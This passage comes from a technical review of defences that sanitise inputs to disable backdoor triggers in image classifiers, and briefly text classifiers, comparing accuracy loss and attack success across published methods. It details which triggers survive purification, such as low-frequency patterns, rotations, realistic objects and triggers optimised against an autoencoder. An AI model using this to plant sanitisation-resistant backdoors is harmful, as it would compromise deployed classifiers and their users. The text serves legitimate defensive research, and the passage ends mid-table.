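Neither kind of loss would matter much if a sanitiser T could remove the trigger and leave everything else alone. One sure way to disable a trigger B is to make T(B(x)) equal T(x), so that the model receives the same input whether or not the trigger is present. A defender who knows B has to make this hold only for that alteration, while one who doesn't has to make it hold for every alteration that might be a trigger.

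If a thin stripe might be a trigger, the sanitiser has to erase thin stripes wherever they appear, even when a stripe is the only difference between two kinds of fish. It then produces the same output for images with different labels, and Liu and colleagues proved that the best achievable accuracy falls in this case. In practice, a sanitiser only has to change a trigger enough that the network no longer responds to it, so a method can preserve accuracy to the extent that triggers are more fragile than the details that identify objects.

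Triggers and useful details often occupy the same place. The yellow square in the *BadNets* experiments sits on the stop sign, so a defence that cuts out too large an area removes part of the lettering. Defences commonly look for a trigger by covering part of the image and checking whether the prediction changes, but *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) notes that covering part of the object can change it too. The defence in that paper, TRIM, guards against "over-sanitization" by leaving alone any region above a certain size, since a large region is probably the main object or the background. This protects benign images, but presumably also protects any trigger that large.

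An overlay is blended into every pixel of the picture beneath it. A defender who knows the overlay and its blend ratio can recover the original almost exactly. A defender who doesn't know them can't tell from a single pixel with a brightness of 120 whether it is untouched or a mix of 80% of an original value of 100 and 20% of an overlay value of 200. To infer the original from neighbouring pixels, the defender has to assume something about what photographs normally look like.

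A blur removes fine patterns whether they come from a trigger or from fur, feathers or the digits on a distant sign. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that changes only 2 of the 1,024 frequency coefficients that describe each block of a colour channel, one for a middle frequency and one for a high one. A defender who knew which two the attack changed could reset them and keep the other 1,022. A general smoothing filter weakens hundreds of them, and one strong enough to remove the middle frequency also starts to blur shapes.

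The overlap is hardest to avoid in the features that a network uses for classification. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet's training set and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. An attacker may not even need to poison the training data, because some ordinary objects already have a similar effect. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ImageNet network more likely to classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely. A sanitiser that removed every small object that makes one class much more likely would also remove the antlers from images of real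 deer.

Khaddaj and colleagues, writing about finding poisoned images in a training set, conclude that every defence must assume something about triggers or clean data, and that each assumption creates a way for the defence to fail. Their argument seems at least as strong for a sanitiser that receives one image at a time, because it cannot compare images to see which features are suspiciously common. *ODPure* assumes that triggers are high-frequency patterns unlike anything in natural images, so that a diffusion model will restore objects but not triggers. This assumption suits patches and noise, but a realistic hat used as a trigger would probably survive, because the model can restore a hat as it does other objects.

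Harmful changes and useful detail overlap only partly, and some methods separate them better than others. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied training images containing small perturbations designed to stop networks from learning anything useful. The images were passed through an autoencoder that could keep only a limited amount of information. As the limit was tightened, networks trained on the output at first became more accurate on clean test images, because the autoencoder was removing the perturbations. Past a certain point accuracy fell, because it was removing useful features too. The autoencoder also gave higher accuracy than JPEG compression at the same PSNR, so the damage depends on what a method removes as well as how much. These networks were retrained and could adapt to the altered images, so the results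 are weak evidence about the distribution shift that a fixed classifier would face.

### The classification-distortion-perception trade-off

A restorer can aim to reproduce the original image closely, produce a natural-looking one, or help the classifier find the right label, but these aims can conflict. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) showed that a restoration method can't achieve both the lowest distortion and the most natural-looking output. Liu and colleagues later added classification error as a third quantity in this tradeoff.

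They consider an original image X, a degraded version Y and a restored version X̂. (Y stands for the degraded image here, not the label.) Distortion is the average difference between X and X̂, for instance the mean squared error. Perceptual difference is the distance between the probability distributions of original and restored images, and it is zero if restored images as a group are statistically identical to real ones. The third quantity is the error rate of a fixed classifier c₀ on the restored images. They then define

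C(D, P) = the lowest error rate of c₀ that any restoration method can reach with distortion at most D and perceptual difference at most P

and prove that C never rises when D or P increases, and that it is convex for the usual measures of perceptual difference. Demanding a closer or more natural-looking restoration can therefore raise the lowest attainable error rate but never reduce it. Because of the convexity, each further tightening of D or P costs at least as much accuracy as the one before.

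Liu and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. One class, with 70% of the cases, averages −1 and the other averages +1, both with variance 1. The degradation adds noise of variance 1, and the restorer multiplies the noisy number by a constant a. The classifier keeps the boundary that was best for clean numbers, about 0.42. Working through the example gives these figures:

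| Multiplier a | Mean squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 20.4% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 20.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 20.9% |
| 1 (no restoration) | 1.00 | 21.2% |

Distortion is lowest when the multiplier a is 0.67. The restored numbers look most natural when a is about 0.8, because their overall spread then matches that of the originals. Classification error is lowest at a = 0.5, but distortion and naturalness are both worse there.

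The example also separates the two causes of error, information loss and distribution shift. The classifier gets 13.9% of clean numbers wrong. Noise raises the lowest achievable error rate to 20.4%, and no restorer can undo this 6.5-point increase because it comes from lost information. Leaving the noisy numbers unscaled adds another 0.8 points through distribution shift, which the right multiplier removes. The choice of restoration method affects only these 0.8 points.

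The theorem describes the best possible methods, so a poor restorer can still improve on all three measures at once. The theorem alone also doesn't establish how sharp the conflict is, since a flat C would satisfy it. *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024) finds that in a similar toy example the trade-offs emerge once the noise is above zero. If nothing has degraded the signal, as with a benign image before a defence alters it, leaving it alone is optimal for distortion, naturalness and classification together.

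Liu and colleagues also trained networks to restore noisy or low-resolution images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They varied the weights of three terms in the training objective: squared error, a score for realism and the error of a classifier trained on clean images. Better classification came with higher distortion, less natural images or both. With more weight on classification, the restored digits looked worse, but some were easier to recognise, apparently for people as well as the classifier.

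They recommend training the restorer for classification if its purpose is recognition, or skipping restoration and training a classifier on degraded images if the form of the degradation is known. A defender who chooses the sanitiser knows how it degrades benign images, so in theory retraining the classifier on sanitised images would be better than repairing them. Users of third-party models can't retrain the classifier, so they have to make the images suit it instead.

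Training the restorer for classification is also harder for defenders than it was in these experiments. It normally requires labelled images and access to the classifier's internal calculations, and the black-box defender in *SemPurify* has neither. The classifier may also contain a backdoor. If all the training images are benign, a restorer can score well by returning them unchanged, and it would then do the same with triggered images. Training must therefore also reward removing triggers, which again pushes the restorer to alter features the classifier needs.

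## How much accuracy do simple transformations cost as they get stronger?

In published tests, simple transformations lower accuracy on benign images by anywhere from under 1 to over 50 percentage points. Making a transformation stronger usually lowers both accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). How much accuracy falls depends mostly on the transformation and the classifier, while how much ASR falls depends heavily on the trigger. A strong transformation can therefore greatly reduce accuracy and still leave the backdoor working.

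### How the transformations work

ShrinkPad shrinks an image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. Shrinking by more pixels makes the transformation stronger. Shrinking a 32 × 32 image by four pixels gives a 28 × 28 image, which fits on the background in 25 positions. A trigger patch three pixels wide becomes about 2.6 pixels wide and usually changes position, so a network that learned to respond to an exact pattern in an exact corner often fails to respond. A benign image loses 23% of its pixels, and the object in it becomes smaller, often off-centre and next to a black border. On a 224 × 224 image, the same four-pixel shrink removes only 3.5% of the pixels.

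A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ across three pixels, stripes that repeat every p pixels keep this share of their contrast:

½ + ½ · cos(2π/p)

The blur removes stripes one pixel wide, halves the contrast of stripes two pixels wide, and leaves stripes eight pixels wide with 96% of their contrast. It therefore weakens a trigger made of fine noise or sharp edges, but does little to one that varies smoothly across the picture. It also removes equally fine detail from the object.

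JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block by the strengths of 64 wave patterns. It rounds each strength to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for most of the finer patterns. In the brightness table that many encoders use, the step at quality 50 is 16 for the block's average brightness and 99 for the finest pattern. If the finest pattern has a strength of 40, it is rounded to zero and disappears from the image. The steps are about twice as large at quality 25 and about half as large at quality 75, where the same strength is rounded to 50 and the pattern stays in the image. Compression therefore removes triggers and texture that are both faint and fine, and keeps those that are strong or broad.

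Shrinking an image and enlarging it again (down-upscaling) has a similar effect to blurring. Halving the width and height of a 32 × 32 image reduces its 1,024 pixels to 256, each roughly an average of four. Enlarging the result restores the object's original size and position, which avoids ShrinkPad's black border, but ordinary interpolation can't recover the differences among the four pixels in each group.

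### Early tests

Li and colleagues, who later studied physical triggers, introduced ShrinkPad in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020). They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a patch, a blended trigger and a "label-consistent" attack, which poisons only images that already belong to the target class. Shrinking by four pixels lowered the ASR by more than 90% in every case. Flipping the image left to right, which loses no information, failed against the label-consistent attack because its trigger was symmetrical. ShrinkPad generally kept accuracy higher and ASR lower than an autoencoder used as a sanitiser. They report that it also performed about as well as two defences that need clean data or access to the model's weights.

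*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a broader early test, reported less encouraging results. It compared defences against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten backdoored networks per attack and 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per network. Three of the defences altered inputs. One averaged the network's predictions over 100 copies of the image with slight random noise added, another shrank the image to 95% of its size and enlarged it again, and the third passed it through an autoencoder. The table gives the results in percentage points.

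| Transformation | Accuracy lost without a backdoor | Accuracy lost with a backdoor | Median fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over noisy copies | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Shrinking to 95% and enlarging | 4.0 | 4.0 to 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Autoencoder | 11.2 | 10.8 to 11.9 | 16.0 |

The medians leave out an attack that adds a separate trigger-recognising module to the network instead of training the backdoor into it. That module needs an almost exact copy of the trigger, and all three transformations cut the attack's success by nearly 90 points.

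Accuracy fell by almost the same amount whether or not the network had a backdoor. Even shrinking images very slightly, from 32 pixels to about 30, lowered accuracy by more than 4 points on average and barely affected six of the eight attacks. If one image in a thousand carried a trigger, a defence with the median result would cause about 2,000 errors on benign images for every attack it prevented.

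The autoencoder stopped more attacks but lowered accuracy on benign data more than twice as much, which Pang and colleagues describe as a trade-off between robustness and utility. Its protection was also fragile. When they optimised a 6 × 6 trigger to survive a similar autoencoder, the ASR against that defence rose by 80%.

### Raising the strength of one transformation

Different transformations remove different things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of strength. In the *REFINE* paper, Chen and colleagues varied one setting at a time on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor. They increased the padding that ShrinkPad adds around the shrunken image, and the share of the image that BDMAE hides and redraws. As either setting rose, the benign images' features shifted, and both the attack success rate and the accuracy on benign images fell.

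They support this with a theorem about how far a transformation can change a network's predictions:

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

Here x is an image, x̃ is the transformed image, F(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and K is the number of classes. The symbols μ and μ̃ stand for the distributions of the network's internal features before and after the transformation. W₁ is the smallest average distance the features would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and α depends on how the transformation maps images to outputs. For a fixed α, if the features of triggered images hardly move, the predictions hardly change, and most of these images keep the attacker's label. Chen and colleagues conclude that a defence that preserves features to protect accuracy also tends to preserve the backdoor.

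The theorem doesn't prove that moving the features a long way must cause errors, because it only gives an upper limit on how much predictions change. It also applies to benign and triggered images separately, so it doesn't rule out a transformation that moves the triggered ones far and the benign ones very little. And α can be extremely large for a transformation with little randomness, and then the limit rules out almost nothing. The measured fall in accuracy is better evidence for the trade-off than the theorem.

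The same paper tested ShrinkPad against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Leaving aside PhysicalBA, accuracy on benign images fell by between 6.2 and 7.1 points for every network, but the remaining ASR varied enormously:

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended (overlay) | 91.04% | 83.95% | 5.94% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 91.34% | 84.42% | 9.34% |
| Label-consistent | 92.12% | 85.87% | 9.61% |
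| BadNets (patch) | 91.24% | 84.51% | 13.37% |
| PhysicalBA | 93.77% | 90.07% | 13.67% |
| WaNet (warp) | 91.15% | 84.45% | 34.79% |
| BATT (rotation) | 92.48% | 86.13% | 100% |

ShrinkPad lowered accuracy by more than 6 points and gave no protection against BATT, whose trigger is a rotation of the whole image. A rotated image is still rotated after ShrinkPad shrinks and moves it.

The PhysicalBA network lost only 3.7 points, probably because its training data included shifted and shrunken images like those ShrinkPad produces. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding network lost no accuracy (71.64% before and 71.80% after), while the BadNets network lost 4 points. This suggests that distribution shift causes much of ShrinkPad's usual accuracy loss, and that suitable training can prevent it. But the same training also seems to have helped the backdoor survive. On the ImageNet subset,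 PhysicalBA still had an ASR of 56.73% after ShrinkPad, compared with 2.65% for the ordinary patch.

The accuracy lost to ShrinkPad also differs greatly between papers. Miah and Bi used the same type of network (ResNet-18) as Chen and colleagues, but in their tests on CIFAR-10, average accuracy over ten attacks fell from 93.3% to 69.6%. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 93.7% to 28.1%. Miah and Bi blame the padding, but the two groups may also have shrunk images by different amounts or trained their networks with different kinds of image variation. An accuracy figure for ShrinkPad is therefore hard to interpret without the shrink size and some account of how the classifier was trained.

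### Which transformation disrupts triggers best?

In a preliminary study, Miah and Bi compared ten image operations, most of them paired with a second step to roughly restore the image. They tried shrinking to half size and enlarging, blurring with a 5 × 5 filter and sharpening, adding noise and removing it, JPEG compression at quality 50, and rotating by 15 degrees and back. The others were elastic deformation, cropping, perspective changes, median filtering and colour jittering. They applied each operation to input images for CIFAR-10 networks with five backdoors: a patch, an overlay, a warp, a faint wave pattern and a reduction in the number of colour levels.

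Shrinking and enlarging reduced ASR the most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening. The proposed explanation is that many triggers depend on the exact placement of pixels, so merging neighbouring pixels breaks up the pattern. This fits the arithmetic above, since halving an image's width and height removes three-quarters of its pixel values.

The study is a useful guide to what disrupts triggers, but it doesn't establish which transformation offers the best trade-off. It used only 100 images, and it ranked the operations by the fall in ASR after testing each at a single strength. Shrinking to half size is a drastic change to a 32-pixel image, so it may have ranked first partly because it was applied more strongly than the others. In *TrojanZoo*, shrinking to 95% had almost no effect on most attacks. It would be fairer to adjust each transformation until it lowers accuracy by the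 same amount, say 3 points, and then compare the remaining ASR.

### When accuracy falls but the backdoor survives

In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how common transformations affect a range of older attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their results for JPEG compression at quality 75 and a Gaussian blur three pixels wide. Each cell gives accuracy on benign images followed by the ASR.

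| Trigger | No defence | JPEG | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 93.2% / 73.8% | 79.1% / 50.8% | 39.9% / 3.3% |
| Overlay (Blended) | 93.7% / 94.1% | 79.0% / 66.3% | 42.6% / 2.6% |
| Fewer colour levels (BPP) | 91.9% / 76.4% | 81.7% / 2.0% | 47.1% / 2.0% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 91.1% / 72.0% | 60.4% / 50.6% | 17.9% / 58.7% |
| Low-frequency pattern (LF) | 93.5% / 86.1% | 79.6% / 86.7% | 39.5% / 88.0% |

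Blurring lowered the accuracy of both the patch network and the low-frequency network by more than 50 points. It almost eliminated the patch attack but made the low-frequency attack slightly more successful. Xu and colleagues also tried shifting the colours, reducing them to 32 levels per channel and applying small geometric distortions. Against the low-frequency trigger, all five transformations lowered accuracy by 7 to 54 points, and none brought the ASR below 78%.

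ASR could also be high after such heavy damage because the network labels most blurred images as the target class, with or without a trigger. The accuracy figure rules this out for the low-frequency attack. If blurring alone sent 88% of the other classes' images to the target class, at most 12% of those images could be classified correctly. Even if every target-class image were classified correctly, overall accuracy on ten equal classes could not exceed 20.8%, but it was 39.5%, so the trigger must have survived the blur in many images. For the warp attack, the same calculation allows an accuracy of up to 47%, well above the measured 17.9%, so the blur alone could account for the whole ASR.

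The size of these losses is less certain than the survival of the trigger. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same kind with 100 classes, the paper reports losses of less than 1 point for five networks and between 45 and 62 points for the other four, all from a blur with nominally the same settings. The blur may have differed between runs, since its strength depends on how its weights are spread as well as on its width. A loss of 54 points should therefore not be taken as typical of a three-pixel blur. Whatever the exact setting, the blur made most benign images unrecognisable to the network without disabling the low-frequency trigger.

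JPEG compression did little better with object detectors. *BadDet+* tested a range of quality settings on two detectors, FCOS and DINO, with backdoors that made them either mislabel a triggered object or miss it altogether. No setting substantially reduced the ASR without a significant loss of mAP, the detectors' overall score. Against the mislabelling attacks, the best setting was quality 25, which is heavy compression, but the ASR was still above 60% in every case and the detectors correctly labelled fewer than 45% of the triggered objects. Most of the paper's experiments used a plain blue square as the trigger, and JPEG preserves flat areas of strong colour well. The researchers suspect that other transformations that need little computation would do no better, but they tested only JPEG.

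### Deleting and rewriting words

Text sanitisers involve the same choice of strength. ONION, a 2021 defence by Qi, Chen and colleagues, looks for trigger words that don't fit their sentence, such as a meaningless "cf" in a film review. It deletes each word in turn, measures how much more predictable the rest of the sentence becomes to a language model, and removes the words whose deletion increases predictability by more than a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more triggers but also removes unusual words that matter, such as "plodding" in a negative review. A trigger that is an ordinary phrase or a writing style may contain no odd word to delete. Paraphrasing the whole text can remove some of these triggers but may change the meaning. The loss of accuracy can be much smaller than for blurred images, as it was for the two text defences in the *Antares-Smaug* tests.

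## Can generative models restore what sanitisation removes?

Generative models can recover much of the accuracy that sanitisation removes, but they can also bring back the trigger or change the object. In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that adds random noise to an image and then restores the image with a diffusion model. Across ten backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, average accuracy on benign images was 90.9% with no defence, 55.9% with noise alone and 88.5% with noise and restoration. Restoration recovered about 33 of the 35 points lost. Those 33 points had been lost to distribution shift, since no restorer can recover evidence that the noise has destroyed.

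The main methods all damage the image and then repair it with a model trained on other images. They differ in how much of the image they damage and in what information the model has for the repair.

| Method | How it damages the image | What guides the restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Februus | Cuts out the region that most influences the prediction | The rest of the image |
| BDMAE | Masks regions that score as suspicious | The rest of the image |
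| DataElixir | Adds noise to the whole image, several times over | The noisy image |
| SampDetox | Adds light noise everywhere and heavy noise to suspicious pixels | The noisy image |
| ZIP | Blurs the whole image, and in some tests removes its colour | The blurred or colourless copy |
| Lite-BD | Shrinks the image | The shrunken image |
| SemPurify | Blurs the whole image | The blurred image, plus a description taken from the original |

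### Cutting out a region and refilling it

Februus (2020) uses GradCAM to find the part of an image that most influenced the network's prediction. It cuts out that part and fills the hole with a generative adversarial network, a generator trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. GradCAM needs the classifier's internal calculations, so a defender with only black-box access can't use Februus.

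Februus assumes that the most influential region of an image is the trigger. In a benign image, that region is usually the object, so Februus may cut out a dog's head and replace it with a generated one. This probably explains much of the accuracy loss on benign images in *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023), which tested Februus on eight backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy fell by between 19.6 and 25.5 points, and five of the eight attacks still succeeded at least 89% of the time. One of those five used a small patch, the kind of trigger that Februus should handle best, so the implementation or its settings may have suited these images badly.

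A better generator doesn't help much if the defence keeps removing the object in the image. Sancdifi, a later method, hides parts of the image with 2,000 random masks to find which parts matter to the classifier, then regenerates those parts with a diffusion model. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered the average accuracy of their ten CIFAR-10 networks from 90.9% to 75.5%.

BDMAE chooses regions more carefully. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained on ImageNet photographs to fill in hidden parts of a picture. BDMAE repeatedly hides parts of the input, refills them, and scores each region by how much the refilling changes the picture and the classifier's prediction. It then masks and refills only the high-scoring regions. This requires many queries to the classifier but no access to its weights.

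BDMAE leaves most of a benign image unaltered, and its autoencoder fills in only the holes. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a network with a patch backdoor, BDMAE lowered benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points and the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.98% to 1.12%. For a network with an overlay backdoor, benign accuracy fell by 1.7 points and the ASR stayed at 99.88%, because an overlay has no single region for BDMAE to find. Although the average loss is small, classes that differ in only one marking are at risk. If a hole covers the marking, the autoencoder fills it with plausible fur or feathers, and the rest of the picture may not show which kind was there.

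### How the noise level sets the strength

DataElixir and SampDetox damage the image with the noise that diffusion models use in their own training. After t steps of noising, the image x has become

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is random noise with variance 1 in every pixel, and a_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t rises. If the pixel values of the image also have variance 1, the ratio of signal to noise is a_t/(1 − a_t). At a_t = 0.8 the signal has four times the power of the noise, and at a_t = 0.5 they are equal. (Photographs on the usual scale from −1 to 1 have a variance well below 1, so their real ratios are lower.)

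A pattern can survive noise that swamps each of its pixels, because it covers many of them. Take two images, and let d² be the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. An ideal observer who knows both images, and has to decide which of them lies under the noise, is wrong with probability

Φ(−(d/2) · √(a_t/(1 − a_t)))

Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives d = 2. The observer misses that change 2.3% of the time at a_t = 0.8 and 15.9% of the time at a_t = 0.5. For a block of 2 × 2 such pixels, d is 4, and the error rate is below 0.01% at a_t = 0.8 and 2.3% at a_t = 0.5. Real classifiers are far from ideal observers and make errors under much weaker noise.

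The formula is the same whether the two images differ by a trigger or by the spot that separates two species of bird. Noise strong enough to hide a trigger hides a useful detail of the same size equally well. Yang and colleagues prove a closely related result: each step of noising reduces the statistical distance between a clean image and its triggered copy. They take this as the theoretical basis for removing triggers with noise, but the proof uses no property of triggers, so it also applies to two benign images from different classes. The distance they use (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is d²/2 times the signal-to-noise ratio, so for any pair of images it falls by a factor of four as a_t goes from 0.8 to 0.5.

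The number of steps is a poor guide to noise strength, because diffusion models add noise on different schedules. DataElixir uses 150 steps. On the standard schedule for the type of model it uses on CIFAR-10, this gives an a_t of about 0.79 and noise with a typical size of 66 brightness levels out of 255, relative to the image. SampDetox uses a gentler schedule, with 20 steps for its light noise and up to 120 for its heavy noise. These give an a_t of about 0.998 and 0.96, or noise of roughly 5 and 26 brightness levels.

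### Light noise everywhere, heavy noise in places

SampDetox is based on a pattern that Yang and colleagues observed in ten attacks on CIFAR-10. They added noise to triggered images until the predicted label changed, and compared the amount needed with how visible the trigger was. Light noise was enough for every faint trigger, and the triggers that resisted it were all easy to see. A defence could therefore use light noise against triggers too faint to detect and reserve heavy noise for visible ones.

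SampDetox first adds light noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model. It then compares the result with the input, pixel by pixel, using the structural similarity score SSIM. A diffusion model that has never learned the trigger should restore the object well and the trigger badly, so pixels that differ a lot are suspicious. SampDetox then adds more noise to the pixels that changed more, and denoises the image again.

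SampDetox needed both stages. Against a trigger of visible waves across the whole image, the ASR was still 92.33% after the light noise and fell to 11.03% after the second stage. The second stage changed accuracy on benign images by less than 2 points for every network, because few pixels in those images looked suspicious. The same comparison could still mark a harmless but unusual feature, such as a sticker on a car, as suspicious if the diffusion model restores it badly. SampDetox would then add heavy noise there and replace the feature with something more ordinary.

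Yang and colleagues also varied the light noise on its own, without the second stage, and averaged the results over attacks with faint triggers.

| Steps of light noise | Accuracy on benign images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.07% | 27.58% |
| 10 | 91.22% | 12.96% |
| 20 | 90.65% | 1.73% |
| 30 | 86.77% | 1.71% |
| 40 | 82.30% | 1.72% |

Each increase in noise up to 20 steps lowered the attack success rate (ASR) further, with a small loss of accuracy. Going from 20 to 40 steps lowered accuracy by another 8.4 points and did not reduce the ASR further. Yang and colleagues recommend 20 steps, but they could see where the ASR levelled off because they had the triggers. A defender without the triggers has to guess, and adding more steps to be safe can lower accuracy substantially.

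In tests with visible triggers, raising the limit on the heavy noise from 120 to 250 steps left accuracy on benign images at about 92%, but the share of triggered images that received their true label (PA) fell from 85.22% to 77.03%. The ASR barely changed. The additional noise damaged the part of the object around the trigger, and accuracy on benign images doesn't measure that damage.

### Repeated noise, and its use on training sets

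Zhou and colleagues designed DataElixir for someone who owns a training set that may contain poisoned images. They first train a network on the whole set, so it learns any backdoor the set contains. Each training image then goes through five rounds of noising and denoising, and the last ten images from each round give 50 versions of it, which the network labels. Versions of a benign image should keep its original label. Versions of a poisoned image should get the attacker's label at first, then switch to the true class once the noise has removed the trigger.

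If the second most common label appears at least five times among the 50, DataElixir treats the image as suspicious. It then looks for a class with an abnormal number or mixture of suspicious images, because that class is probably the attacker's target. It relabels the suspicious images in that class and replaces each with one of its 50 versions. It picks a version that differs considerably from the original, because a large difference probably means the trigger is gone.

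New networks trained on the purified CIFAR-10 sets had an average accuracy of 93.05% and an average ASR of 1.13%. The backdoored networks had almost the same accuracy, 93.09%. The strong noise did little harm partly because DataElixir leaves most benign images alone, wrongly marking only 1.27% of them as poisoned. Like the results for other cleaned training sets, these figures don't measure how much sanitising test inputs lowers accuracy.

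DataElixir still leaves most benign images alone when applied at test time, but a fixed classifier has to label the ones it does alter. Each round also starts from the output of the previous one, so any detail the diffusion model gets wrong carries over into the next round. This may be why Yu and colleagues found such a low PA when they used DataElixir on traffic signs with a patch trigger.

### Restoring only what the blur removed

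ZIP, the method of Shi and colleagues, constrains the diffusion model more. ZIP first blurs the image by averaging small blocks of pixels. The diffusion model then gradually turns random noise into a new picture that has to match the blurred image.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Their average is 25, so the blurred image contains 25 in place of all four. The original block is the sum of a coarse part that survives the blur (25, 25, 25, 25) and a fine part that doesn't (−15, −5, +5, +15). For a blur A and an enlargement A† that returns the image to its original size, every image splits in this way:

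x = A†A·x + (I − A†A)·x

The first term is the coarse part, or range-space component, and the second is the fine part, or null-space component. I leaves the image unchanged. At every step, ZIP takes the coarse part from the blurred input, with a suitable amount of noise, and the diffusion model generates the fine part. Towards the end, ZIP gradually loosens this constraint so that the model has more influence on the result.

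Any fine part that sums to zero within the block fits the blurred image equally well. The model could draw +15, +5, −5, −15, which reverses the block, and the average would still be 25. It will tend to draw the version that is more common in its training pictures. ZIP is therefore unlikely to move or repaint an object, but it can straighten a curved beak or turn a mottled coat into a striped one.

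The constraint also preserves part of the trigger. For the version without the final loosening, Shi and colleagues prove that the restored image equals the ideal clean image plus A†A·p, the coarse part of the trigger p, apart from an error in the fine part. They argue that this remainder is usually negligible because most triggers are faint or consist mainly of fine detail. A chequerboard of single black and white pixels averages out to grey, but a patch of one colour that fills whole blocks passes through the blur unchanged, because the average of equal pixels is the same value.

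A stronger blur removes more of the trigger but requires the model to generate more of the image. Shi and colleagues varied the width of the blocks on Imagenette. Each cell gives accuracy on benign images followed by the attack success rate (ASR).

| Trigger | No defence | 2-pixel blocks | 4-pixel blocks | 8-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 85.0% / 94.5% | 84.1% / 7.6% | 82.8% / 7.2% | 72.4% / 13.4% |
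| Overlay (Blended) | 86.1% / 99.9% | 84.1% / 26.1% | 81.4% / 8.4% | 71.0% / 7.7% |
| PhysicalBA | 90.7% / 72.9% | 90.2% / 22.9% | 87.3% / 10.9% | 76.6% / 19.4% |

With 8-pixel blocks, accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points even though the diffusion model was still restoring the images. The attack success rate for the patch also rose, probably because the classifier assigned some images to the target class through ordinary error. The trigger itself seems to have stopped working, since triggered images received their true label 72.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as benign ones.

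The best width depends on the trigger. Two pixels were enough for the patch, but the overlay needed four. The main results for ZIP on Imagenette match the 2-pixel figures for the patch and the 4-pixel figures for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose the width this way and would have to accept either the lower accuracy of wider blocks or the higher ASR of narrower ones.

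Shi and colleagues also tested blurring without restoration. On Imagenette, blurring alone lowered average accuracy from 87.3% to 81.8%, and ZIP raised it to 84.2%, recovering a little under half of the loss. On CIFAR-10, blurring lowered it from 82.6% to 52.0%, and ZIP raised it to 77.2%, recovering about four fifths of the loss. But for CIFAR-10, ZIP also used a greyscale copy of the image, which keeps fine differences in brightness that the blurred copy lacks. Some of the recovered accuracy probably came from the greyscale copy rather than from what the diffusion model had learned about images.

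### Shrinking and super-resolution

Miah and Bi use a cheaper kind of restorer in Lite-BD. The defence shrinks the image by a randomly chosen factor and then enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which has learned to add plausible detail to small pictures. One version uses a network called Real-ESRGAN and the other uses SwinIR. Neither needs training on the defender's images. (If the classifier's label doesn't change, a further stage filters out bands of frequencies.)

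They expect the trigger to disappear because super-resolution networks learn from natural images, in which triggers don't occur. This reasoning holds only for the parts of a trigger that shrinking has removed. A plain patch shrunk from six pixels wide to three is still a plain patch, and a good enlargement gives it sharp edges again. In their tests on CIFAR-10 the patch backdoor failed, with an ASR of 2.4%, but on traffic signs its ASR was 54.4% with Real-ESRGAN and 46.5% with SwinIR.

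The choice of restoration model can matter as much as the damage done to the image beforehand. Against the Trojan attack on traffic signs, the version using Real-ESRGAN gave 68.7% accuracy on benign images and an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.5%, while the version using SwinIR gave 91.7% accuracy and an ASR of 83.0%. SwinIR apparently preserved more of the image, including the trigger. The two versions may also have shrunk the images by different amounts, since one network enlarges images fourfold and the other twofold.

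### Describing the image before blurring it

The restorers in ZIP and Lite-BD receive only the damaged image, while SemPurify also gives its restorer information from the original. Before blurring the input, Yu and colleagues run it through an image-tagging model called RAM, which produces tags and embeddings. The tags are words for the main contents, such as "church", "tower" and "cloudy". The embeddings are long lists of numbers from inside the model that record visual features in much more detail.

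Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from text, then redraws the image. The blurred copy sets the layout, the tags serve as the text input, and an added component feeds in the embeddings. Yu and colleagues use pretrained weights and do no further training on the datasets they test.

The usual limit on restoration still holds, but this arrangement avoids it because the embeddings capture evidence before the blur removes it. A trigger can also get through in the embeddings if the tagging model responds to it. Yu and colleagues show a picture of a church with a patch that makes the classifier answer "dog". The patch added two tags, "daylight" and "lead to", neither related to dogs. A trigger that is a recognisable object would be harder to keep out, since a good tagging model should describe it.

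They tested the two kinds of description separately on Imagenette. For the network with a patch backdoor, base accuracy was 84.58%.

| Guidance for the restorer | Accuracy on benign images | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
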